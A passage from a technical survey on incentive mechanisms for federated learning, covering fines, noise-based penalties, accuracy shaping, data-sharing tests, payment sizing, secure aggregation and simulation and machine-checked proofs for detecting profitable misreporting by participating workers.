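The server can raise the limit by applying robust aggregation to the scores. It could pay each worker the median, rather than the average, of its scores against all nine peers, with each score averaged over many coordinates. In a coalition of four, each member has three colluding peers and six honest ones, so its median score is zero. Honest workers have five honest peers and still earn 0.18. With five colluders, both groups earn zero, so only a coalition of six or more could profit. However, this rule would still pay a worker for copying the last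 average update, and it would pay a hospital nothing if its data agreed with only a minority of its peers.

### Recent work that combines filtering with rewards

*A Bayesian Incentive Mechanism for Poison-Resilient Federated Learning* (2025) tests a payment mechanism that also filters updates, using images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (FashionMNIST). When the share of malicious workers rose from 30% to 50%, the accuracy of plain Federated Averaging on the digits fell from 95.3% to 43.5%. With the mechanism, accuracy stayed above 96.7%. Krum also did worse than the mechanism. With 40% malicious workers, the mechanism reached 97.0% accuracy on digits and 80.3% on clothing.

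The experimenters fixed the number of malicious workers, so these figures show how well the filter works but not whether the payments deter anyone. A rule that only compares reports with one another can't guarantee such a result when 50% of the workers are malicious.

A newer approach pays workers only if their reports are close enough together, so an attacker who wants the reward has to keep its false reports close to the others. Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali (2026), in *Game of Coding*, assume that the server asks several workers for the same number and that honest answers are wrong by at most $\Delta$. If the largest and smallest reports differ by at most $\eta\Delta$, the server accepts the reports and uses the midpoint of those two. Otherwise it rejects all the reports and pays nobody. Honest reports never differ by more than $2\Delta$, but if $\eta$ is 2, an adversary can make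 the server reject often. The server therefore announces a larger $\eta$, chosen to give the best result after the adversary has responded.

In one example, $\Delta$ is 1 and only one worker is honest. The adversary wants a large error but also wants the server to accept. The server's payoff is 25 times the probability of acceptance minus the mean squared error.

| $\eta$ | Probability of acceptance | Mean squared error | Server's payoff |
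|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.37 | 2.10 | 7.2 |
| 6.75 (the best choice) | 0.81 | 10.07 | 10.1 |

The method works without an honest majority, but it loses considerable accuracy. The accepted result's mean squared error is about 30 times that of the honest worker's own answer, which is 0.33.

The adversary gains nothing by adding identities, because the server uses only the largest and smallest reports and a false report between them has no effect. A second false report on the other side of the honest one would use up part of the permitted range and pull the midpoint back towards the truth. *Game of Coding* (2024) had already examined one honest worker among a growing number of adversarial ones.

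This approach suits rented computing power better than private data, because it assumes that all honest workers are computing the same thing. Two honest hospitals could easily report gradients that differ by more than the permitted range. A Byzantine worker that doesn't want the reward could also make the server reject every round.

*Game of Coding for Vector-Valued Computations* (2026) extends the method to vectors such as gradients. *VISTA* (2026) applies it over many rounds of training, adjusting the acceptance threshold and the learning rate as it goes. For general vectors, the equilibrium is known only for two workers. VISTA also assumes the server knows how the adversary weighs damage against reward, and leaves the case where the server must learn this for future work.

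## Paying in model quality when money cannot change hands

Fines and deposits only work if workers can pay them. Hospitals and universities often can't, because the law may forbid a hospital to sell patient records and funding rules often stop researchers from treating data as a commercial asset, as Hakim, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (2026) note in *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms*. But the server controls the trained model, which the workers want. Standard federated learning gives everybody the same model, which Procaccia and colleagues call a non-excludable public good because a worker benefits from it whether or not it contributed. The server can instead use accuracy in place of money by returning a worse model to a worker whose report looks false.

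### Noise instead of a fine

Dorner and colleagues adapted their distance charge in this way for rivals that estimate the same mean. Instead of the average report $\bar m$, worker $i$ receives

$$\bar m + \sqrt{C}\,\lVert m_i-\bar m\rVert\,\epsilon_i ,$$

where $\epsilon_i$ is random noise with mean zero and variance 1. The noise raises the squared error of the estimate by $C\lVert m_i-\bar m\rVert^2$, which is what the worker would have paid in money.

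The gain and loss from adding noise to a report are the same as under the monetary charge, except that the worker now bears the loss as error in its own estimate, which it weights by $\lambda_i$. If all workers rely equally on what the server returns, the lie is unprofitable when

$$C > \frac{1}{\lambda_i(N-1)^2-1}.$$

For $\lambda_i=1$ this is the same threshold as for the monetary charge, 0.0125 with ten workers.

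However, a fine moves money from one worker to another, while noise destroys accuracy that nobody gets back. Honest reports also differ from the average, so honest workers receive noisy estimates as well. Their best response is to put a weight of $C/(1+C)$ on their own data. If an honest report has variance 1, each worker's error is then

$$\frac1N+\Big(1-\frac1N\Big)\frac{C}{1+C}.$$

With ten workers and $C$ at twice the threshold, the error is 0.122, compared with 0.1 if the server returned the plain average. With three workers it is 0.6 instead of 0.33, and with 100 workers it is only about 2% higher than with the plain average.

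### The condition missing from the proof

Earlier versions of the paper stated that honesty is a Nash equilibrium under this rule without limiting how workers use the estimate. This was wrong because a worker can ignore the server's estimate and use only its own data. Noise in the estimate then can't hurt it, so it can add unlimited noise to its report and ruin everyone else's estimate. Dorner and colleagues found the error while trying to formalise their results with a language model in Lean, a system in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and they explain the correction in Remark 5.3.

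The corrected Theorem 5.2 requires each worker to put a weight on its own data of less than

$$1-\frac{1}{\sqrt{C\lambda_i(N-1)^2(1+C)}} .$$

The server can bring this limit close to 1 by raising $C$, but honest workers then receive noisier estimates. The table gives both figures for ten workers with $\lambda_i=1$.

| $C$ | Largest weight the theorem allows on a worker's own data | Honest worker's error |
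|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.55 |

Since training alone gives an error of 1, the highest of these charges uses up half of the benefit of collaborating.

Dorner and colleagues argue that the limit is reasonable for workers committed to improving their own estimate at least a little, but a purely rational rival has no such commitment. At $C=0.025$, a worker that abandons the shared estimate raises its own error by 0.88 and recovers this loss by adding noise of variance 90 to its report. It does better still by giving the shared estimate about half the weight, in which case noise of variance 45 is enough.

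A worker can lose at most the benefit of collaborating, so that benefit works like a deposit. As with deposits, the server can remove the incentive to lie by clipping reports. If it clipped every report to within 5 of the average in this example, neither lie would benefit the worker.

### Accuracy matched to contribution

Noise can also discourage workers from contributing too little. *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning* (Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan, 2022) studies workers that want an accurate model but incur a cost for each example they collect. If the server gives everybody the full model, only the worker with the lowest cost collects anything, and it collects no more than it would alone. Karimireddy and colleagues call this catastrophic free-riding.

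Suppose a model trained on $m$ examples has an accuracy of $0.95-2/\sqrt m$, and a worker collects another example only if it raises accuracy by at least 0.001. A worker training alone collects 100 examples and reaches an accuracy of 0.75. If ten such workers share everything, they still collect only 100 examples in total.

The remedy is accuracy shaping, which ties the accuracy $a_i$ of worker $i$'s model to the number of examples $m_i$ that it contributes:

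$$a_i=\begin{cases} a(m_i) & \text{if } m_i\le m_i^*\\ a(m_i^*)+(c_i+\varepsilon)(m_i-m_i^*) & \text{if } m_i^*\le m_i\le m_i^{\max}\\ a\big(\sum_j m_j\big) & \text{if } m_i\ge m_i^{\max}.\end{cases}$$

Here $a(m)$ is the accuracy that $m$ examples give, $c_i$ is the worker's cost per example and $m_i^*$ is the number of examples it would collect alone. Up to $m_i^*$, the worker gets a model no better than its own data would produce. Beyond that, each extra example raises its accuracy by slightly more than $c_i$, until it gets the full model at $m_i^{\max}$. In equilibrium every worker gets the full model, so the server never has to carry out its threat to give a worse one. Under the noise rule, honest workers always lose some accuracy.

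Accuracy shaping collects the most data of any rule that workers would willingly join, but it leaves them no better off than training alone. Hakim and colleagues propose a rule that lets workers keep the benefit of collaborating. Every pair exchanges examples one for one, up to the size of the smaller collection. If three workers collect 10, 20 and 50 examples, they end up with 30, 50 and 80. The table compares the rules for the ten workers above.

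| Rule | Examples each worker collects | Accuracy | Accuracy minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train alone | 100 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Give everybody the full model | 10 on average | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Exchange one for one | 46 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Accuracy shaping | 261 | 0.91 | 0.65 |

Both remedies depend on facts that the server may be unable to check. Karimireddy and colleagues assume in their main result that the server knows each worker's cost. If the server relied on workers' claims instead, a worker whose true cost is 0.001 per example could claim 0.002. The server would then offer it the full model for 169 examples instead of 261, and the worker's payoff would rise from 0.65 to 0.74. They also describe a version for unknown costs, in which the server has to give up some of the data to make honesty worthwhile.

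*FACT or Fiction* (Bornstein, Mohamed and colleagues, 2024) makes reporting the true cost a dominant strategy, but it uses penalties and payments between workers, which the hospitals can't make. It also doesn't address false gradients. Hakim and colleagues get honest reports of costs and benefits without money, but only if the platform enforces the contributions it assigns. Otherwise, a worker can understate how much data it is willing to collect, so that the platform asks the others for more, and then collect extra data itself to trade for theirs.

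More seriously, both remedies count examples, so a worker that invents 261 records spends nothing on data and still gets the full model. Karimireddy and colleagues acknowledge that a practical version would need to verify the data. They also assume that every example is equally valuable, which isn't true when workers' data differ.

### Comparing a submission with the others' data

*Mechanism Design for Collaborative Normal Mean Estimation* (Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy, 2023) considers workers who can invent data. Each of $N$ workers can draw samples from the same normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, at a cost of $c$ per sample. A worker wants to minimise its penalty, the squared error of its estimate of the mean plus its sampling costs.

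Suppose there are 25 workers, $\sigma$ is 100 and $c$ is 1. A worker on its own does best by collecting 100 samples, which gives it a penalty of 200. If all 25 workers collect 20 samples each and pool them, each has a penalty of 40, the lowest possible when everyone collects the same number. But a worker that collects nothing while the others collect 20 each has a penalty of only 21. Requiring every worker to submit 20 samples doesn't help, because a worker can submit made-up samples and leave them out of its own estimate.

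1. The server draws 20 samples from the other workers' submissions and returns them unchanged.
2. It compares the mean of these samples with the mean of the worker's submission.
3. It adds noise to the other 460 samples, with a variance proportional to the squared difference between the two means, and returns them too.
4. The worker estimates the mean from its own data, the 20 clean samples and the 460 noisy ones, giving less weight to noisier data.

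If a worker sends invented numbers far from the truth, the noisy samples it gets back are useless, and it is left with 20 clean samples and a penalty of 500, much worse than working alone. A worker that collects five samples and invents 20 with the same mean gets, on average, 2.5 times as much noise as an honest worker.

Chen and colleagues prove that collecting 20 samples and reporting them honestly is a Nash equilibrium, that workers do better by joining than by working alone, and that the total penalty is at most twice the minimum. In this example, their formula gives a penalty of about 75 per worker. Most of the loss comes from the noise that honest workers receive because their samples also differ by chance.

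The loss depends on what workers can do. If they can withhold data but not alter them, simply requiring a minimum contribution achieves the lowest possible penalty. If they can alter data but have to use the server's estimate, as when the server installs the model directly on a phone, a similar mechanism can come arbitrarily close to that penalty. But if workers can compute their own estimates, they can weight the data better than the server does, which lets them collect less.

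*Collaborative Mean Estimation Among Heterogeneous Strategic Agents* (Clinton, Chen and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to workers whose data-collection costs differ. Minimizing the total penalty would then require the worker with the lowest cost to collect all the data. With 25 workers, that worker's penalty would be 2.6 times what it would be alone, so it would leave. The paper's mechanism keeps every worker willing to join, and its total penalty is at most $\sqrt N$ times the lowest achievable under that condition. If sharing each kind of data on its own would benefit every worker, the factor is also at most 8, which is the tighter bound above 64 workers. In the worst case, no mechanism can avoid the $\sqrt N$ growth.

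They also prove that if honesty is a dominant strategy, every worker's penalty is at least half of what it would be working alone, however many workers join. In the example, the penalty would be at least 100, so requiring this stronger form of incentive compatibility would add more to each worker's penalty than the noise does.

### Two-sample tests for other kinds of data

Comparing means can miss fake data with the right mean. *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (Clinton, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares whole distributions instead. It adapts the Cramér-von Mises test, which checks whether two samples come from the same distribution. The server picks one value at random from the other workers' data and finds what share of their remaining data is at or below it. The server then predicts this share from the worker's submission, and the worker's loss is the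 squared error of the prediction. For text or images, the server first uses a neural network to turn each example into a list of numbers, and averages the losses over those numbers.

The simplest prediction is the share in the worker's own data, but it encourages hedging, as the distance charge does. In one simulation, each worker tosses the same coin, whose bias comes from a known distribution centred on a fair coin. A worker that sees three heads in three tosses should expect about 71% heads from the others, so adding an invented tail brings its data closer to what it expects from them. All three standard tests that Clinton and colleagues tried rewarded at least one kind of invented toss. In their own mechanism, the server itself calculates the 71% from the true data and the known distribution. Honesty is then an exact Nash equilibrium, and more genuine data lower the expected loss.

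Servers rarely know such a distribution for text or images, and the calculation can be very slow. A simpler version goes back to counting shares, after adding some of the other workers' data to the worker's submission. If the enlarged submission has $n$ examples and the server compares it with $z$ others, Theorem 3 limits the gain from lying to

$$\varepsilon=\frac14\Big(\frac1n+\frac1z\Big).$$

This guarantee is weaker than it looks because the same expression also limits an honest worker's expected loss. Since loss cannot be negative, a small $\varepsilon$ shows that an honest worker has little left to gain by lying, but not that lying would raise its loss much. The server can lower $\varepsilon$ by adding more of the other workers' data, but the worker's own examples then affect the score less, so inventing examples raises its loss less.

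The experiments give better evidence that fake data raise a worker's loss. One worker doubled its set of questions about articles by adding sentences that a small language model invented. Its average loss rose from 0.0003 to 0.0011 with 500 genuine sentences, and from 0.00003 to 0.0005 with 2,500. Flower pictures from an image generator also raised the loss. The standard tests caught these fakes too, and the worker did not try to optimise them against the score.

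Instead of paying money, the server can use a worker's score to decide how much of the other workers' data to use for that worker's model. Clinton and colleagues prove that this mechanism is truthful and that workers do at least as well by joining as by staying out, but their proof uses the version with a known distribution.

### From one estimate to many rounds of gradients

These rules all assume that workers want to learn about the same distribution, and the data-sharing mechanisms also require them to submit data instead of gradients. Dorner and colleagues' noise rule needs only reports, but they prove it for a single estimate of a mean, and their theorem for many rounds of training uses monetary payments.

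Training gives workers more ways to get around a degraded model. Workers need the current model to compute their gradients, so if the server degrades only the final model, a worker can keep its copy from the previous round. If the server adds fresh noise in every round, a worker can average its last 100 copies once the model has nearly stopped changing, which cuts the variance of the noise by a factor of about 100. Noise during training also hurts the other workers, because a worker with a distorted model computes its gradient at the wrong point. Even its honest report is then wrong and may stand out more in the next round. A worker that receives a good model can also share it with one that doesn't.

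Past rounds of training also weaken the incentive to be honest, because the last update gives workers prior knowledge of the mean gradient. Chen and colleagues assume that workers have no prior knowledge and judge a strategy by its worst case. Their proof shows that a worker with prior knowledge would shrink its data towards its prior mean. In the example with 25 workers, a worker whose prior has a variance of 500, equal to that of its sample mean, would move every sample halfway there. For means in many dimensions, Chen and colleagues prove honesty only up to an error that shrinks as $1/N$, and they expect that other learning problems will also allow only approximate honesty.

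Heterogeneity causes the same problem as it does with fines, because an honest hospital with unusual patients gets the noisiest model. *Towards Realistic Mechanisms That Incentivize Federated Participation and Contribution* (2023) applies accuracy shaping to federated training, where workers keep their data, which may differ in kind. The server degrades a low contributor's model by adding noise or training it further on a skewed subset of data. The mechanism also pays money to workers that contribute more than they would use alone. Bornstein and colleagues point out that it assumes honest workers.

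Model quality can't motivate a worker that has no use for the model. The noise rule requires $\lambda_i$ to exceed $1/(N-1)^2$, but $\lambda_i$ is zero for a worker that wants only money, so no $C$ is large enough. Bittensor's workers, for example, want tokens, and the network couldn't easily withhold the model from them, since their reports are public.

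## Setting the size of the payments and testing the rule

If a server penalizes workers by fining them or sending them a worse model, the penalty must exceed the most that any worker could gain from a false report. That gain depends on how much money the model is worth to the worker, which the server doesn't know.

### Guessing the largest stake

The threshold for the distance charge, $C > 1/((N-1)^2-1)$, assumes that a worker values one unit of reward at one unit of money. If a rival would pay $w$ to raise the others' average squared error by 1, the threshold becomes

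$$C > \frac{w}{(N-1)^2-1},$$

which is $w/80$ with ten workers. Call $w$ the worker's stake.

Suppose ten workers each contribute one noisy sample, with variance 1, to estimate a number. One is a firm that competes with the others and has a stake of a million dollars. Another is a hospital with no competitors. The hospital's true value differs from everyone else's by 0.5, and it would pay 40,000 dollars to lower its squared error by 1. Joining lowers that error from 1 to 0.30, which is worth 27,900 dollars to the hospital. The server guesses the largest stake and sets $C$ at twice the threshold for that guess. All amounts in the table are in thousands of dollars.

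| Guess of the largest stake | $C$ | Firm's profit from adding noise of variance 10 | Hospital's average payment | Hospital's gain from joining, after payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (ten times too low) | 2.5 | 80 | 0.5 | 27.4 |
| 1,000 (correct) | 25 | −100 | 5 | 22.9 |
| 10,000 (ten times too high) | 250 | −1,900 | 50 | −22.1 |

With the low guess, the firm gains 100 from the noise and pays 20. Each further unit of variance earns it another 8, so the firm adds as much noise as the server's clipping allows. With the high guess, the firm stays honest, but the hospital would pay 50 for a benefit of 27.9, so it leaves.

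Any $C$ between 12.5 and about 140 would have deterred the firm and kept the hospital. If the hospital's value had differed by 1 instead of 0.5, joining would have been worth only 3.6 to it and would have cost it at least 10, so no $C$ would have done both.

In training over many rounds, a low guess does harm more gradually. The coefficients that Dorner and colleagues, Chakarov and colleagues, and Chen and Wang derive all grow in proportion to a constant that bounds how fast a worker's reward changes. If the server's guess at this constant is ten times too low, the theorems still bound the size of a rational worker's lies, but the bound is ten times looser.

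Asking workers for their stakes wouldn't help, because a firm that plans to lie and an honest hospital with unusual data both want a low $C$ and would understate them. The server can get a rough upper limit on a stake from the revenue that depends on the model or from the price of a comparable commercial model.

Jurca and Faltings (2006), in *Minimum Payments that Reward Honest Reputation Feedback*, treat the same problem for buyers who review a plumber. For each possible lie, they divide what the buyer could gain from it by the payments the buyer would lose by telling it. Multiplying all payments by the largest of these ratios makes every lie unprofitable.

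In the paper's plumber example, a buyer gains 6% of the plumber's price from a false complaint and 2% from false praise. The cheapest payments that keep the buyer honest are 8.6% of the price when two buyers both report good work, 10% when both report bad work, and nothing when they disagree. (The paper prints the 10% payment against a pair of reports that disagree, which would violate its own conditions.) These payments cost 7% of the price on average, while payments based on standard scoring rules cost two to three times as much.

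When the gains from lying are unknown, Jurca and Faltings reverse the calculation by fixing the budget and looking for the payments that deter lying for the largest possible gain. With the same budget of 0.07, that gain is 0.047, so a buyer who would gain 0.06 from a false complaint would still lie.

A federated server can choose $C$ in the same way. If it decides that a hospital like the one in the example should pay at most 20, then $C$ is 100, which deters every rival with a stake below 8 million dollars. This calculation needs a formula for how much a participant gains by lying. For neural networks, Dorner and colleagues acknowledge that theory does not give a strong candidate for $C$, so the designer has to find it by simulation.

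### Honest workers who look like cheats

The distance charge depends only on the reports, so an honest hospital with unusual patients pays as much as a cheat whose shifted gradient is equally far from the others. If nine of ten workers agree and the tenth reports a gradient that differs by $D$, the tenth pays $0.8\,CD^2$ in either case. Raising $C$ raises both charges by the same factor.

A careful attacker can pay less than the hospital. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026) describes an attack called A Little Is Enough, in which the attacker shifts each parameter by $z$ standard deviations from the honest mean, so that its report stays within the natural spread. If nine honest reports have variance 1 and the attacker knows their mean, it pays $0.8\,C(z^2-1)$ on average. When $z$ is below 1, it receives money, because its report contains no noise and is closer to the average than a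 typical honest report.

The server could compare workers only within groups that have similar data, such as children's hospitals. Smaller groups need a higher charge, because each worker has more influence on the group's average. With ten workers and a stake of 1, the threshold for $C$ rises from 0.0125 to 0.017 in groups of five and 0.03 in groups of three. In groups of two, no value of $C$ works. Groups also make collusion easier, since three colluders in a group of five would each receive $0.1\,CD^2$. A hospital whose patients are unlike any other hospital's would not fit into a group.

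The server could also adjust the reference point for differences it already knows about. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* similarly adjusts scores for how common each answer is on each task. The adjustment must not come from the worker's own past reports. Suppose the server subtracts a worker's average deviation over the last 100 rounds. A worker that starts shifting its gradient by $D$ pays the full charge at first, then less each round, and nothing after 100 rounds. In total it pays about 34 times the full charge for one round, even if it keeps lying for 10,000 rounds. Basing the adjustment on audits of a few rounds would be safer, though the server would have to repeat the audits as the model changes.

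The server could also charge only for distances above a limit, which must be large enough to allow for honest noise. If honest reports have variance 1, about 96% of them are within 2 of the average, so 2 is a reasonable limit. But a worker that can predict the average from the last update can shift its report by 2 in every round and pay almost nothing. This moves the average by 0.2 and raises each rival's squared error by about 0.04, which is worth $40,000 to the firm in the earlier example.

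A fixed allowance avoids these loopholes. If the server pays the hospital 5 regardless of what it reports, the hospital breaks even when $C = 25$, and its incentives don't change. The server then needs evidence that the hospital's data are unusual, because every worker would want the allowance.

Small federations have fewer options. A common remedy for heterogeneity is bucketing, which averages randomly chosen groups of reports before applying a median. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* points out that the number of buckets must exceed twice the number of Byzantine workers. Four hospitals make at most two buckets, so the method can't protect them against even one Byzantine hospital. Six hospitals make at most three buckets, which is just enough to protect against one.

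### Payments when the server can't see the reports

Secure aggregation hides individual reports from the server, which needs them to calculate the distance and length charges, peer prediction payments and loss scores. In a simple version, each pair of workers agrees on a random number, which one worker adds to its report and the other subtracts from its own. If the reports are 4 and 6 and the random number is 731, the server receives 735 and −725, which still sum to 10.

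The gradient version of VCG starts from a trained model, where all the workers' gradients sum to about zero. The sum of the other workers' gradients, which appears to be all the method needs, is therefore approximately the missing worker's gradient with the sign reversed.

The length charge is the easiest to keep when updates are hidden, because it needs only one number per worker. In the protocol of *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), each worker commits separately to its update scaled to length 1 and to the original length. If workers revealed only the length, the server could charge for it without learning the update's direction. *Armadillo* (2025) lets a worker prove that its hidden update is shorter than a limit. This proof replaces clipping, but it doesn't reveal the length, so the server can't calculate the charge.

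The distance charge needs slightly more, since

$$\lVert m_i-\bar m\rVert^2 = \lVert m_i\rVert^2 - 2\langle m_i,\bar m\rangle + \lVert\bar m\rVert^2 .$$

Once the server has published the average $\bar m$, each worker could in principle report its length and its inner product with $\bar m$, and prove both against its commitments.

Loss scores are harder. Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leave-One-Out*, point out that under secure aggregation only worker $i$ can calculate the model without its own update, because only it knows that update. To get leave-one-out values, the server therefore has to ask each worker to grade itself. They propose two scores that need no further information:

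- **Fair-Private** averages the value that a worker's update adds to the old model and the value lost by removing it from the new one. The worker still grades itself.
- **Everybody-Else** has each worker report how much the others achieved without it. Worker $i$'s score is the sum of the other workers' answers, since $i$ belongs to every group they describe.

Both scores are then rescaled to add up to the total improvement. The table shows both scores for the four workers with one parameter, at $x=2$ with a learning rate of 0.1.

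| | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Worker 3 | Worker 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest report | 4 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Fair-Private | 0.191 | 0.096 | 0 | 0.143 |
| Everybody-Else | 0.117 | 0.106 | 0.096 | 0.112 |

Everybody-Else ranks the workers correctly but gives them similar scores. Worker 3 sent zero and still earns 82% as much as worker 1, so a lazy worker has little reason to start computing. The rescaling also lets a worker raise its own score by lowering the others' scores. If worker 1 claims that the others achieved nothing without it, its score rises from 0.117 to 0.143.

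In tests on three sets of medical images and on small photographs, both scores came closer to the Shapley ranking than leave-one-out did. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues assume that workers train honestly, don't collude and lie only about scores, so the tests don't show how the scores would affect the gradients workers send.

Other protocols calculate scores without revealing the updates. *Secure Shapley Value for Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Zheng, Cao and Yoshikawa, 2022) uses homomorphic encryption, which allows a server to compute on encrypted numbers. Its first method encrypts both the models and the test data, which is slow because multiplying two encrypted numbers takes a lot of computation. Its second method combines encryption with other privacy techniques to avoid those multiplications, and skips test examples that barely affect the result.

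*SLVR* (2025) uses secure multi-party computation. The computing parties compare each update's length with a multiple of the median length, then measure how much the update improves accuracy on other workers' private validation data. A server could base payments on these scores, using the hospitals' own validation data. But a hospital with unusual patients would still score badly on the other hospitals' data.

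### Searching for a profitable lie

Once the designer has chosen a rule and a range for $C$, they can use simulation to check whether any worker gains by deviating. The published experiments on charges mostly tested workers who scaled up their gradients or added noise. A fuller test includes at least the following.

| Deviation | What the worker sends | Rules most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Scale up | Its gradient times 1.1 to 10 | Plain averaging |
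| Scale down | Its gradient times 0.1 to 0.9 | Length charge |
| Send zero | Zero, or a tiny random vector | Length charge, separate loss scores |
| Add noise | Its gradient plus noise | Plain averaging among rivals |
| Shrink towards the last average | A mix of its gradient and the last update | Distance charge |
| Copy | The last update or another worker's report | Peer prediction, loss scores |
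| Skip the work | An old gradient, or one from a tenth of the examples | Any rule without audits |
| Act in pairs | Two matching shifts, or one lie that benefits both | Distance charge, length charge, VCG |

1. Give each simulated worker a stake and a cost of computing, and subtract the cost whenever it computes a gradient. Otherwise, skipping the work can never look profitable.
2. Train with every worker honest and record each worker's payoff.
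3. Change one worker's behavior to one of the deviations and train again with the same random batches, so that luck accounts for less of the difference. Repeat for every worker, deviation and strength.
4. Refine the search around the best deviations, combine them, and let the worker change its strategy during training.
5. Repeat the search for pairs of workers, adding their payoffs together because one can pay the other.
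6. Rerun the best deviations with new random batches. The largest of many noisy results is usually too high.
7. Report the largest gain for any worker or pair, the most that any honest worker paid, and how many honest workers would have done better alone.

The table shows the results of a search over scaling factors in the four-worker example under the length charge, when the coefficients $C$ sum to 0.1 over the run.

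| Who deviates | Best factor found | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | 0.77 | 0.025 |
| Worker 2 | 2.15 | 0.015 |
| Worker 3 | 0.94 | 0.004 |
| Worker 4 | 0.96 | 0.0003 |
| Workers 1 and 2 | Worker 2 multiplies by 10 | 0.79 |

Testing only worker 1 with factors above 1 would have revealed no problem. Worker 2 gains by scaling up, partly because worker 3 then pays the others more. The average gain for a single worker is 0.011, less than half the largest gain.

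The pair does far better. When worker 2 multiplies its gradient by ten, it loses 0.10, but worker 1 gains 0.89 and can easily compensate worker 2. Raising $C$ wouldn't obviously help, since worker 3 would then pay the pair even more.

The designer should then repeat the search with more heterogeneity, for instance by giving each worker fewer kinds of images. In the example with the firm and the hospital, increasing the hospital's difference from 0.5 to 1 at the correct $C$ of 25 raises its payment from 5 to 20 and lowers the value of joining from 27.9 to 3.6. Workers whose data differ most could therefore leave under a rule that passed every test on similar data.

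### What simulation misses

The largest gain from misreporting that a simulation finds is only a lower limit on the largest gain possible. *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility* (Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik, 2019) studies when such an estimate can be trusted, in auctions where bidders may misreport their values. The method samples the other bidders' values, computes the average gain for each pair of true and reported values on a finite grid, and takes the largest.

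The grid can miss a profitable lie because payoffs can jump between grid points. For example, in an auction where the highest bidder wins, a slightly higher bid can change who gets the item. Balcan and colleagues proved that a fine enough grid works if the jumps don't cluster too closely. For several common auctions, the error then shrinks as one over the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes about four times as many samples.

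Nobody has proved a similar guarantee for training neural networks. The distance and length charges change smoothly with the report, so a coarse grid may be enough for them. Krum, an audit with a pass mark and Gauntlet's cut-off after the top 15 workers all have jumps, and the search needs many more points near those jumps. A grid over all possible gradient reports is infeasible, so the search covers only the families of lies that the designer thought of.

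Simulation results also depend on the stakes and costs the designer assumed. Simulations usually test one worker or pair against honest colleagues, so they don't show whether workers who already lie would return to honesty. The designer can check this by starting some runs with everyone copying the last update, then testing whether a single worker gains by becoming honest.

### What a machine-checked proof adds

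A correct proof covers every strategy in the class it assumes, including those that no simulation tried. Lean, the proof checker that exposed the missing condition in Dorner and colleagues' noise rule, can verify that a proof is correct. Garg (2026), in *EconCSLib*, used a language model to translate 20 papers on economics and computation into Lean. None had a fatal mistake, but several had unstated assumptions, small errors or incorrect proofs of true theorems. Formalising one paper took about a week's quota on a 200-dollar-a-month subscription.

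Lean checks that the conclusion follows from the assumptions as written in Lean. It can't check whether the translation into Lean matches the paper's intended meaning, and Garg found that most formalisation errors arise in that translation. His workflow has a second language model translate the Lean statements back into ordinary mathematics and a third compare the result with the original. People had checked only a few of the translations.

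Lean also can't check whether the assumptions fit real workers. It would accept a theorem that allows only scaling factors of at least 1, even though workers under the length charge want to use factors below 1. The designer should therefore list the reports that a proved theorem excludes and focus the simulation on those.
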